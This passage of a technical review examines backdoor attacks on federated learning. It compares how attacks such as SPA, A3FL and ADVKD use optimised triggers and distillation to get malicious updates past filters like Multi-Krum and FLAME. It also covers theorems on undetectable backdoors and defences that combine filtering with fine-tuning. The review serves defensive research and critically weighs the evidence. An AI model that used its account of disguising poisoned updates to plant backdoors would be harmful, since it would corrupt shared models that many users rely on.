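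The SPA experiments compared it with five other attacks, including ordinary poisoning, PGD and A3FL. A3FL, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, searches for a trigger that pushes the current global model towards the target class and still works on a copy of that model trained to ignore the trigger. It has no distillation term.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. BackdoorIndicator is a defence that adds a test task to the global model and checks how each client's training affects that task.

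| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 67.03% | 0.40% | 0.26% | 3.51% |
| PGD | 67.32% | 0.71% | 0.20% | 11.27% |
| A3FL | 98.86% | 96.03% | 98.60% | 53.90% |
| SPA | 99.91% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 98.31% |

SPA left accuracy on ordinary images at about 92% under the first two defences. It also reached at least 98.7% under both Multi-Krum and FLAME on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

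PGD's failure suggests that limiting how far the parameters move is not enough to pass these filters, at least with the settings Zhu and colleagues used. A3FL's success casts doubt on the view that distillation is the key. Across the three datasets, A3FL beat ordinary poisoning by 95 to 99 points under Multi-Krum and FLAME, and SPA beat A3FL by only 0.5 to 4.5 points. Since SPA and A3FL both optimise their triggers, the trigger may account for most of SPA's success against these two defences.

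SPA had a clearer advantage in other tests. Under BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10, it beat A3FL by 44 points. When three attackers each pursued a different target class, SPA's average success rate was 94.7% under Multi-Krum, compared with 78.2% for A3FL, and 99.0% under FLAME, compared with 79.4%. Zhu and colleagues explain that aligning each trigger with its own target class keeps the backdoors from interfering with one another. This may be right, but the two attacks also optimise their triggers differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment.

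### What alignment adds

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of SPA in turn to measure their effects. Four of their results on CIFAR-10 show how alignment, distillation and trigger optimisation combine. Here, distillation means the loss term for trigger-free images.

| Training | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | Fixed | 80.8% | 17.9% |
| Alignment and distillation | Fixed | 89.2% | 68.1% |
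| Alignment only | Optimised | 83.5% | 56.7% |
| Alignment and distillation | Optimised | 92.6% | 99.9% |

Alignment alone was a poor attack. Adding distillation raised the success rate by 50 percentage points with a fixed trigger, a pattern blended over the whole image, and by 43 points with an optimised trigger, so SPA does depend on distillation. But with the fixed trigger, alignment and distillation together only matched the 67.0% success rate of ordinary poisoning, and left clean accuracy three points lower. The same training reached only 54.0% with a fixed pixel pattern, but 97.9% with an optimised one.

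None of these results shows how much alignment helps the attack get past a filter. The ablation's figures for the complete method are identical to those that Zhu and colleagues report without a defence, so the ablation measures how strong the backdoor is, not how well it avoids detection. Testing a fixed trigger with alignment and distillation under Multi-Krum and FLAME would have answered the question directly. If that version got past the defences and ordinary poisoning with the same trigger did not, the difference would be due to the training method.

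Two further tests measured how much distillation weakens the attack. Giving the distillation term much more weight barely reduced SPA's success rate, whereas in ADVKD-REG a larger weight weakened the backdoor. This fits the difference between their teachers, since SPA's supervises only trigger-free images. However, the trigger in these runs was optimised, which may have made the backdoor easier to keep. The distance measure mattered more. Replacing SPA's measure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence cut its success rate to 69.4% and clean accuracy to 87.7%. This does not test ADVKD, which applies the divergence to class probabilities rather than internal features.

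### BackFed and the meaning of a high success rate

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for running published attacks and defences under common conditions. It includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, but neither ADVKD nor SPA. Its tests of ordinary poisoning and A3FL are still useful because they report both the attack success rate and how many malicious updates each filter caught.

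In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random in each round. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and the success rate is an average over the last 30. The Multi-Krum server was given the number of malicious updates it had received in each round, which a real server would not have. IBA, the third attack in the table, trains a separate network to generate triggers.

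| Attack | Success with no defence | Caught by Multi-Krum | Success under Multi-Krum | Caught by FLAME | Success under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 58.2% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 84.5% | 60.5% | 10.3% | 99.6% |
| IBA | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |

Multi-Krum caught nearly the same share of updates from all three attacks, yet their success rates were 12%, 61% and 100%. The optimised triggers made the few updates that got through more effective, or worked with little contribution from them, but did not make updates harder to detect. Dao and colleagues observed success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned the model, because an optimised trigger exploits weaknesses the model already has.

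A high success rate for an optimised trigger is therefore weak evidence that a filter accepted the malicious updates. This matters for SPA because Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of its updates Multi-Krum and FLAME accepted, or how well its trigger works on an unpoisoned model. They describe the trigger as using a "natural backdoor" in the global model. ADVKD's evidence is stronger in this respect because its trigger is fixed and Wang and colleagues counted how often Multi-Krum selected its updates.

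Zhu and colleagues' figure of 96.03% for A3FL under Multi-Krum may be too high. They followed the original implementations of the attacks they compared, and Dao and colleagues found in their benchmark that A3FL's official code lets triggered images take values outside the valid range. Correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. The benchmark's lower figure of 60.5%, obtained with ten times as many malicious clients, also suggests that 96.03% is too high, although the training settings differed too. Under FLAME the two papers report similar figures, 98.6% and 99.6%.

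They disagree sharply about ordinary poisoning under FLAME, which succeeded 0.26% of the time in one paper and 84.2% in the other. The tests by Lian and colleagues fall in between. All three papers used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

| Tests by | Malicious clients | Expected number of malicious updates | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 of 100, for 100 rounds | 10 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
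| Lian and colleagues | 4 of 100, for 200 rounds | 80 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| Dao and colleagues | 10 of 100, for 300 rounds | 300 | 12.2% | 84.2% |

The success rate rises with the number of malicious updates, as would be expected if a filter lets a few through each time. Other conditions also differed. The benchmark's model was only 74% accurate when the attack began, compared with about 92% in the SPA tests, and false labels stand out less when a model's predictions are uncertain. The benchmark's attackers also poisoned 20 of every 64 training images, compared with 5 of 64 in the tests by Lian and colleagues.

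In the benchmark, ordinary poisoning was more successful with FLAME than with no defence. In rounds with an attacker, about 96% of the updates FLAME discarded were honest. Discarding honest updates increases the influence of the malicious ones that remain. If a server removes four honest updates from a group of ten and keeps the single malicious one, the attacker's share of the average grows from a tenth to a sixth. An attack that passes such a filter may therefore succeed because the filter removed honest updates, rather than because the attack was disguised.

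### Measurement and coverage

Wang and colleagues' published formula for the success rate counts images already in the target class, which does not fit some of their results. With ten balanced classes, a failed backdoor should score close to 10% under this formula, yet the paper reports several success rates close to zero. The researchers may have left those images out without saying so. If they did follow the formula, the best lone attacker under FLAME on CIFAR-10 succeeded on about 22% of images from other classes, rather than the reported 30%. The results for four attackers would fall by only one or two points.

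Random variation matters more for the smaller gains. Wang and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between repeated runs. Lian and colleagues ran each configuration with five random seeds. On CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attack, the effect of splitting the trigger ranged from −26.2 to +4.3 points, and the effect of adding attackers ranged from +20.9 to +48.2. These ranges come from a different experiment, but they are a reason for caution about a 12-point gain under FLAME. Variation of this size matters much less for results such as those on EMNIST, where one variant succeeded and the others failed almost completely.

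ADVKD also does not test whether its backdoor persists after the attack ends. Its attackers took part in every round, so the reported success rates were measured under constant attack. Honest training usually weakens a backdoor once the attack ends, and the restraint in ADVKD-REG might make the backdoor weaker from the start. Zhu and colleagues did test persistence for SPA, using three malicious clients. With no defence, its success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. A3FL lasted about as long, so long persistence does not require distillation either. The other attacks faded quickly. Zhang and colleagues had already found that, under norm clipping, A3FL's success rate stayed above 80% for 1,000 rounds after an attack by five clients.

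The choice of defences leaves other gaps. Wang and colleagues tested only Multi-Krum and FLAME. They left out FoolsGold, although it is designed to detect clients with a shared goal, like the four in their experiments. Zhu and colleagues included FoolsGold but tested it against a single attacker, the case it handles worst, and even ordinary poisoning succeeded 61.5% of the time. They also varied how skewed the clients' data were and found that SPA's success rate stayed above 99%. Those figures match the results without a defence, so they do not show how skewed data affect SPA's ability to pass a filter.

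The teams that designed ADVKD and SPA produced all the results for these attacks, using only small images. The largest networks were ResNet-18 for ADVKD, and ResNet-34 and VGG19 for SPA. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset the two papers share, and the colour images in the SPA tests may favour optimised triggers. On FEMNIST, a greyscale set of handwritten characters, Dao and colleagues found that A3FL succeeded 60.1% of the time with no defence and only 3.4% under Krum. They attribute this to the smaller, simpler images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. ADVKD-REG had its clearest successes on similar images, so distillation may be most useful to attackers where trigger optimisation is least effective. Testing both methods on the same greyscale data, with equal numbers of attackers and a count of accepted updates, would show whether this is true.

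## How far detection by anomaly can go

Distillation is only one way to make a malicious update look ordinary. How much a server can achieve by searching for unusual updates depends on which of these claims is true:

- An attacker can imitate any single statistic, such as an update's length or its distance from its neighbours, and still plant a backdoor.
- An attacker who knows how a defence works can do the same for everything that defence measures.
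- No detector can work, whatever it measures.

Many experiments support the claim about single statistics. Fewer tests support the claim about every known defence, and most of them give the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. The claim that no detector can work is based on theorems about situations that differ from federated learning in important ways.

### Imitating a single statistic

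Many different updates can have the same length or the same Krum score, and some of them may carry a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this in 2018 by adding a detector's measure of anomaly to the attacker's training loss.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tried a similar approach against five defences. Their backdoor made the model classify unmodified photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, as trucks. The attacker took part in one round in ten. Training on the mislabelled photographs alone got past norm clipping but had difficulty with Krum and Multi-Krum. When the attacker also limited how far its model moved from the global model, the attack got past all five defences. Krum strengthened the attack in some cases, because when Krum selects a malicious update, the server discards every honest one. The researchers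 did not claim that their attack would beat every defence.

Limiting the distance does not always work for the attacker. In the SPA experiments, an attack of this kind with a different trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time under Multi-Krum and FLAME. The attacker also needs some idea of what honest updates look like, but *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports that an attacker who cannot see them can still get past Krum.

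### Imitating whatever a known defence measures

Fenaux and colleagues tested the broader claim with an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round before submitting its own. No real client has all this information. The researchers assumed it because a defence that survives this attacker should also survive weaker ones, which is also why cryptographers assume a very capable opponent.

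They describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, it is

$$\delta = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\Delta_i\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{f}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\Delta_i\right]\right\rVert$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, which averages out the randomness of training. For a model with two parameters, if the average honest update is (1, 0) and the average malicious update is (0.4, 0.8), the differences are 0.6 and −0.8, and $\delta$ is 1.

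Filters and robust rules work better as $\delta$ grows, because honest clients are in the majority and a distant update is easier to recognise or limit. However, any filter that accepts updates must accept some with a small deviation. To find out whether a small deviation is enough for a useful backdoor, Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack for each of 13 defences and tested seven of them. They used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and 20 clients, and counted a defence as broken if the attack success rate reached 50%.

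Two of the defences in the table are new to this comparison. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups, then takes the median of those averages for each parameter.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | Success rate with that number | Success rate with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
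| None | 1 | 99.62% | 99.99% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.49% | 99.97% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34% | 99.98% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.47% | 98.70% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | 98.25% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.81% | 99.99% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86% | 99.30% |

Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients. One client in 20 (5%) is within that range, but four in 20 (20%) is well above it. Multi-Metrics, which combines several measures, was therefore defeated only by an attacker with more clients than most real attackers are likely to control.

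These results make it plausible that a well-informed attacker can defeat any published filter, but they don't prove it. Only three of the seven tested defences (Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics) filter out whole updates. Fenaux and colleagues expect four newer outlier detectors to fail because these rely on similar principles, but they did not run their attacks on them. They also gave the attacker the honest updates, so the tests do not show how much the attacker's success depended on that knowledge.

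*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* acknowledges that attackers can try to evade any source of evidence. Its defence, FedMAST, checks whether several signs of anomaly agree with one another and how they change from round to round, instead of adding them into one score. An attacker would then have to keep a whole pattern of behaviour consistent, which should be harder than matching a few distances, but an attacker who knows the pattern can still try.

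### Theorems about rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons to expect backdoors to be hard to prevent or find. Their main theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples, inputs that a small, deliberate change causes a model to misclassify. Suppose changes of length at most $\varepsilon$ are enough to make a model misclassify $k$ rare inputs. Under certain conditions, a change to the weights $W$ of a single layer can then make the model misclassify the same inputs unaltered, while its answers on a given set of ordinary inputs stay the same. The size of the change is at most

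$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to all these inputs are. It is close to zero if some responses nearly duplicate others. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $k = 100$ and $\rho = 2$, the limit is 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.5.

The proof treats the new weights as a solution to a set of linear equations. Each ordinary input must produce the same response as before, and each rare input must produce the response its altered version would have produced. If the layer has enough neurons, many sets of weights satisfy all the equations, and the proof uses the set closest to the original weights.

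The theorem suggests that a working backdoor may need only a small change, which a server that measures distance could miss. But the proof requires a layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, counting both rare and ordinary ones. A layer of 4,096 neurons would be too small for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a client could find them or that they would survive averaging with other updates.

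The same theorem gives a lower limit on the change, and this limit rises as the backdoored inputs become more like ordinary ones. This fits the earlier explanation of why false labels on triggered images stand out.

Another of their results concerns a defender who has the trained network and a function that gives the correct output for every input, and wants to detect whether the two ever differ. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" or "false" to each variable makes a logical formula true. A network can encode the formula so that its output is wrong for some input only if such an assignment exists. A method that found a difference whenever one existed would therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

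This result concerns the hardest cases and does not show that the networks produced by ordinary training, or the backdoors that attackers plant in them, are hard to examine. It also treats any difference from the correct function as a backdoor. A classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels 8% of its test images even without an attack, so a defender has to solve a different problem, which is to distinguish planted errors from ordinary ones.

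The last of the three results describes a backdoor that a search is unlikely to find. Each input has $n$ values, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the network behaves abnormally only when their average exceeds a threshold. Otherwise its output is constant, so a gradient-based search has no gradient to follow. The published proof sketch sets the threshold at one half, which about half of all inputs exceed, but the argument also works with a higher threshold. If the threshold is three quarters, the chance that a random input exceeds it is at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than one in $10^{166}$ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

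But the guarantee depends on the defender drawing inputs from the distribution that the theorem assumes, which is random noise. A real photograph of a snowy field may easily have an average brightness above three quarters, so a defender who tested ordinary bright photographs would find the abnormal behaviour at once.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved much stronger results for the case where a customer hires an untrusted company to train a model. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and they constructed backdoors that are undetectable to two kinds of inspector.

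The first inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. The company adds to the model a component that checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. An input with a valid signature in its least noticeable digits activates the backdoor. To find such an input by testing, the inspector would have to forge a signature. This works for any model if secure signatures exist, but the construction isn't designed to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the model's parameters.

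The second inspector has the parameters and the training data, and still cannot find the backdoor. This result applies to simpler models, whose first layer consists of random numbers and whose last layer is the only one trained. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but has a hidden regularity, which lets it reverse the model's decision by adding a secret pattern to an input. An efficient way to detect the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For one of the two model types, that problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and the basis of much of modern cryptography.

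A malicious client in federated learning has much less control than this company:

- It cannot choose the model's initial random numbers, because it starts from the global model.
- It cannot add a component to the architecture, so it would have to build a signature checker from the existing parameters.
- The server averages its update with others and can compare them.
- Honest clients continue to train the model afterwards. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors that survive full inspection would also survive further training.

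The paper shows that signature-based backdoors can survive gradient descent, but in its general construction gradient descent cannot change the network at all. In federated learning this would attract attention, because honest clients' training would suddenly have no effect. The paper also suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not be undetectable in its strict sense.

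In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a version of this suggestion for the related problem of reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If an attacker can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

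Kaneko tested how well an attacker's model and a defender's model could identify triggers, using four language models and inputs of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the attacker's model identified triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's model with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weight for every position, which makes identifying it a version of a cryptographic problem, both models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

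The theorem is of limited use to a server because it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which a server looking for anomalies usually lacks. It also excludes attackers who edit parameters directly, as a malicious client can. But it does show that the cryptographic results do not extend to every backdoor. The triggers in the distillation experiments are image patterns that a network learns from examples, and neither ADVKD nor SPA comes with a proof that its backdoor is hard to detect.

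### Attacks that look like unusual data

A more practical obstacle to detection is that the same evidence can have an innocent explanation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If every photograph with a certain sticker has the label "dog", nobody can tell from the data alone whether an attacker added the stickers or dog owners happen to like them.

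Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Under that assumption, they built a detection method that had theoretical guarantees and also worked in practice. Their result means that every detector depends on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate.

Aggregation has a similar limit. Suppose nine clients send 0 for some parameter and the tenth sends 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth client is honest and has unusual data, but 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule it uses will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

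*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* uses this ambiguity to prove a lower bound on the error that further training cannot remove. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a similar bound by constructing two learning problems that have different solutions but for which a robust rule returns the same result. Unlike the cryptographic theorems, these bounds apply directly to servers that combine updates from clients with different data. However, they concern error on the main task and depend on honest clients differing from one another. If no honest client would send more than 2, the server in the example could safely reject the 10.

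Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues found that anomaly detection can exclude honest clients along with an attacker. They gave mislabelled photographs of Southwest planes to the attacker and correctly labelled ones to ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest ones took part in the same round. In another test, Krum rejected an honest client that had 588 extra photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW, and the global model then classified such planes poorly.

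### What looking ordinary costs the attacker

An attacker who must get past a filter has fewer updates to choose from, so the strongest backdoor they can plant is usually weaker, and never stronger, than it would be without the filter. A filter can therefore be useful even if some malicious updates pass it.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $b_t$ be the strength of a backdoor in the global model after round $t$, and suppose that it works once the strength reaches 10. Honest training removes 2% of it in each round, and the attacker adds an amount $c$:

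$$b_{t+1} = 0.98\,b_t + c$$

One attacker among ten clients sends an update of strength 10 in every round, so averaging gives $c = 1$, and the backdoor works after 12 rounds. If the attacker must reduce the strength to 1 to pass a filter, $c$ falls to 0.1. The backdoor then levels off at 0.1/0.02 = 5 and never works, even though the filter accepts every malicious update.

In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, a single attacker reached a success rate of 99.62% without a defence, while two attackers reached only 55.61% against FLAME, even though they knew all the honest updates. ADVKD also faces a trade-off between disguising the attack and keeping it strong.

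An attacker can also lose very little by evading detection. Optimised triggers work with only small changes to the model, so weak updates may be enough. Some filters also discard honest updates, which gives the attacker's update more weight and offsets part of its lost strength. In the simple model, an attacker among ten clients that reduced its strength from 10 to 1 to be selected by Krum would still have $c = 1$, the same as with no defence.

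A server that tightens its filter to make attacks harder will usually also make its own model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) measured accuracy under several defences on non-IID CIFAR-10 data when there was no attack. Plain averaging reached 71.7%, while three robust-aggregation defences reached between 61.0% and 65.6%.

### Filtering first, then fine-tuning

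A server can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 30 + 50 modulo 100, a user can pick a random number such as 17, have the program compute 30 + 17 = 47 and 50 − 17 = 33, and then have it add the two results to get 80. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the correct sum almost every time.

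This works because addition has a known structure that lets a user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for some other tasks, such as those whose correct answers are close to a linear function or polynomial. Image classification has no such known structure, so a server has to rely on methods without this guarantee.

Fenaux and colleagues use fine-tuning, in which the server continues to train the global model on a small set of clean data. They argue that it removes a backdoor more easily when the deviation $\delta$ is small, because the model then has less far to return. This is the opposite of filtering, which works best when the deviation is large. Each method alone leaves an opening:

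- A filter stops attacks with a deviation above some threshold $\delta_1$.
- Fine-tuning removes backdoors with a deviation below some threshold $\delta_2$.
- An attack can succeed against both only if its deviation lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$.

If a filter stops everything with a deviation above 3 and fine-tuning removes everything with a deviation below 2, an attacker can still succeed with a deviation of 2.5. If fine-tuning removes everything below 3.5, no deviation lets the attacker succeed. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences covers every deviation in this way. They call filters and robust rules the anvil and removal methods the hammer.

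This also explains why some existing combinations fail. FLAME's clustering and clipping both act on large deviations, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that its noise helps mainly when malicious clients are few. A defence that combines fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data, is weaker against large deviations because both methods work best on small ones.

Their own fine-tuning method adapts an earlier one that varies the learning rate in a fixed pattern. The earlier method's high learning rate in its first phase often destroyed federated models, so they limited the size of each training step. The server uses 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set and slightly fewer than the 2,400 that an average client holds. Using more data helped little.

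The researchers paired this method with each of the other defences and again attacked with full knowledge. Three pairings kept the success rate below 50% with eight malicious clients out of 20:

| Filter, followed by fine-tuning | Success rate | Accuracy with the filter alone | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.66% | 80.06% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 26.87% | 79.90% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.51% | 78.61% | 79.56% |

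Without fine-tuning, the same number of attackers achieved a success rate above 98% against each of these filters. The model's accuracy was 84.64% without any defence, so each of the three pairings lowered it by between 5 and 10 percentage points in total. In the table's order, the attack success rates were 12.63%, 19.94% and 37.89% on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, and 21.79%, 11.68% and 37.12% on MNIST.

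Fine-tuning did less well when paired with defences that limit updates rather than reject them. Norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, with an attack success rate of 67.86%. Two malicious clients were enough to defeat median-of-means with or without fine-tuning, although fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 99.81% to 84.73%. Each malicious client can shift the median only slightly for any one parameter, but the shifts add up across parameters. A shift of 0.001 in each of ResNet-18's 11 million parameters moves the model a distance of about 3.3, which may be too far for fine-tuning to reverse.

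### How well the combined result holds up

The three successful pairings are strong evidence that filtering and fine-tuning can support each other. The attackers controlled 40% of the clients and knew everything the honest ones sent, and the result held on two datasets and on non-IID data. But a pairing counted as successful whenever fewer than half of the triggered images reached the target class. At an attack success rate of 35.51%, an attacker with three different images would succeed at least once about 73% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a security vulnerability is dangerous even if an attacker cannot exploit it every time.

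The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. In the experiment, the server's images appear to have been separate from the clients' images, since the server's 2,000 and an average of 2,400 for each of the 20 clients add up to the whole training set of 50,000. This is better than common practice in network intrusion detection. According to *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), researchers in that field typically test defences by giving the server trusted data that overlap with the clients' data, which can make the defence look better than it is.

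Fine-tuning on separate images from the same collection is still an ideal case. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a real server could use public data or data from volunteers. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that federated learning is meant to train on private data that differ from public data. Fine-tuning on data that poorly match the clients' data might remove less of the backdoor, or more of what the model learned from clients with unusual data.

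A server that does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack's success rate, but it can stop fine-tuning when accuracy on ordinary images is highest. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, this kept the success rate below 50% for all three pairings and every number of attackers they tried.

The theory is less well supported than the experiments. Fenaux and colleagues argue for their propositions informally rather than proving them, and they measured success rates and accuracies, not $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The framework therefore did not predict which pairings would work. The deviation also describes an attack incompletely. It compares averages, so two malicious updates that differ from the honest average by equal and opposite amounts have a deviation of zero, even if both are far from every honest update. It also doesn't account for how much honest updates vary. A deviation of 1 is conspicuous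 if honest updates all lie within 0.1 of one another, but not if they are 5 apart.

There is evidence against the assumption that small deviations are easy to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) examined fine-tuning outside federated learning. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the features of triggered images were clearly separate from those of clean images, and adjusting the final layer was enough to remove the backdoor. At 1%, the two sets of features overlapped and this no longer worked. A smaller share of poisoned images should generally change a model less, but here it made the backdoor harder to remove. Versions of fine-tuning that forced the features to change worked much better. The method used by Fenaux and colleagues starts with a high learning rate, which may have a similar effect.

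They tested the combined defences with the attacks they had designed for the filters alone. They argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the filter with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the filter accepts. The argument holds if deviation alone determines how hard a backdoor is to remove. If some backdoors with a small deviation resist fine-tuning, an attacker who prepared for both stages might do better than the attacks they tested. Fang and Chen had already warned that attackers could design backdoors to survive removal.

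### Distillation as a way to lower deviation

In this framework, distillation lowers an attack's deviation, as the distances and Multi-Krum's selections in the ADVKD experiments suggest. If the framework is right, lower deviation should also make the backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning. ADVKD-REG fits this expectation best, because its backdoor is already weaker than an ordinary one.

Fenaux and colleagues did not test ADVKD, SPA or any other attack that uses distillation. Besides their own attacks, they report results for ordinary poisoning, DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin, which they class as an attack with a small deviation. With eight malicious clients, all four had success rates of 3% to 4% against the three best pairings, except that model replacement reached 21.69% against Krum with fine-tuning. They also list constrain-and-scale among the attacks they evaluated, but their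 published results do not include it.

Their fully informed attacker is in one respect a harder test than distillation, because it adapts directly to the filter, while ADVKD only keeps the model's outputs close to the global model's. But distillation could make a backdoor more resistant to fine-tuning. It penalises only changes to the model's outputs on the images used for distillation, so the backdoor may end up in parameters that have little effect on the outputs for ordinary images. Fine-tuning on similar clean images would give those parameters only a weak training signal and might leave much of the backdoor in place.

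SPA is the clearer case for this concern, because its alignment of triggered and genuine images resembles the tangled features that made simple fine-tuning fail at low poisoning rates. ADVKD would test the framework more directly, because researchers can raise the weight on the teacher in steps while keeping the trigger the same. If deviation matters most, then at each step more malicious updates should pass the filter and less of the backdoor should remain after fine-tuning.

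## Defences that do not depend on the distance between updates

Filtering followed by fine-tuning still begins by measuring the distance between updates, which distillation can disguise. Other defences look for a different sign of tampering, rebuild the global model by distillation, or limit a backdoor without trying to find it. Few of them have been tested against an attack like ADVKD or SPA, so their designs are often the best evidence of how well they would work against one.

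### Directions and signs

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that the length of an update is of little use for detecting attacks, especially late in training, when all updates are short. Their defence, AlignIns, computes two other numbers for each update, one of which is the cosine similarity between the update and the parameters of the current global model.

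The other number measures how often the signs of a client's largest changes match the majority's. For each parameter, the server checks whether most clients increased or decreased it. It then takes the 30% of parameters that a client changed most and computes the share that moved in the majority's direction. In a model with ten parameters, the server would compare three of them, and two matches would give 0.67.

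The server rejects an update if either number is more than one standard deviation from the round's median. Suppose six updates have similarities to the global model of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.30. The median is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.068, so the last update is 2.6 standard deviations away and the server rejects it. The other five are within 0.4 standard deviations. Finally, the server takes the median length of the remaining updates, shortens any that exceed it, and averages them all.

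Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The table gives attack success rates averaged over ordinary poisoning, DBA and Neurotoxin.

| Data | No defence | Multi-Krum | AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 61.7% | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 53.6% | 49.6% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 97.5% | 36.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 98.7% | 54.7% | 0.6% |

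Without an attack, AlignIns lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on IID data. On non-IID data, AlignIns lowered it by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on CIFAR-100.

This is still anomaly detection, as Xu and colleagues call it, because the server judges each update by its difference from the median. The threshold is also strict. If honest values followed a bell curve, about 32% of honest updates would fail each check even without an attack.

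The two checks also needed to be combined with an older idea, a limit on the length of updates. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, ordinary poisoning succeeded 94.1% of the time against the sign check alone, 77.6% against the direction check alone and 47.0% against both. Adding the limit reduced the rate to 1.7%.

The result also depends on the thresholds. Doubling both raised the success rate on the same data to 57.5% for ordinary poisoning and 81.3% for PGD. Halving only the direction threshold raised PGD's success rate from 2.3% to 63.6%, although a stricter filter should let fewer malicious updates through. This may be because the server discarded more honest updates, which gave the remaining malicious ones more weight.

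Xu and colleagues designed two attacks for a malicious client that knows how the defence works. In the first, the client copies the signs of a randomly chosen honest update. In the second, it gives every parameter the majority's sign. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded only 2.3% and 1.8% of the time. The second failed because a perfect match with the majority is itself unusual. Neither attack trains the backdoor while keeping both of the numbers the defence checks near the median, which would be a harder test.

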